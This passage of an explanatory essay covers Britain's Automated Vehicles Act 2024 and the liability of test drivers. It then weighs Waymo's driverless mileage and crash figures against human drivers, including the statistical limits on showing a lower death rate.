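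Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns legal roles in advance. Each self-driving vehicle must have an authorised company that answers for how it drives. A person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when it issues a valid request. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties. Companies commit an offence if they give the authorities false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone is then killed or seriously injured. A 2018 Act makes the insurer compensate victims first and recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2025 the government planned to have the 2024 Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

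These rules close much of the legal gap that Burton and colleagues described, because a victim can be compensated without having to explain a neural network's behaviour. They would do less for someone in Vasquez's position. The British immunity covers only authorised vehicles, so a test driver supervising a prototype is still legally the driver. UL 4600 is also written for vehicles that no longer need a supervisor. If a company assigns an employee to supervise unfinished software on the road, that employee can still be prosecuted.

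### What 271 million miles can show

Driverless taxis now provide evidence that did not exist in 2018. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities.

Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if the count was low by chance and the underlying number was closer to nine, the reduction would be about 85 per cent. Seven of Waymo's crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected for human drivers.

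The main doubts are about the comparison with human drivers. Many minor human crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for an estimated 32 per cent that go unreported. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74 per cent instead of 82. The human figure also includes drunk drivers and old cars, but in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models.

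The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body funded by insurers, found a smaller difference over about 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception, though Waymo's own data show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentage, but only a very large error would reverse the result for injuries.

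Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. Its total of about three serious or fatal crashes suggests that the number of fatal crashes is small. For each possible number, the table shows the highest rate consistent with it at 95 per cent confidence.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles |
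|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

The American average of one death per 80 million miles is about 1.2 per 100 million. The fair benchmark for Waymo is uncertain, because it counts vehicles in crashes rather than deaths and leaves out motorways. But against the national figure, a single fatal crash would be enough to prevent Waymo from showing that it has a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo's software need not have caused the crash. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others.

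If Waymo's true rate were half the national one, it would need about 1.7 billion miles, six times its present total, to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating any improvement. Judging by the earlier total that Quartz (2026) reports, it drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. At that pace, it would need about seven more years. The miles would also have to resemble future service, but Quartz notes that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo acknowledges that its present cities get hardly any snow.

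The total also combines many versions of the software. If one release stayed in service for three months and 50 million miles without a death, that record alone would be compatible with a rate of 6 per 100 million miles, five times the national average. Waymo therefore decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, using its own approval criteria and a safety case, and treats the crash record as a later check on that process. This is reasonable as long as each release differs little from the last. But a change that removed protection against a rare event, as Uber's removal of the second employee did, could go unnoticed for tens of millions of miles.
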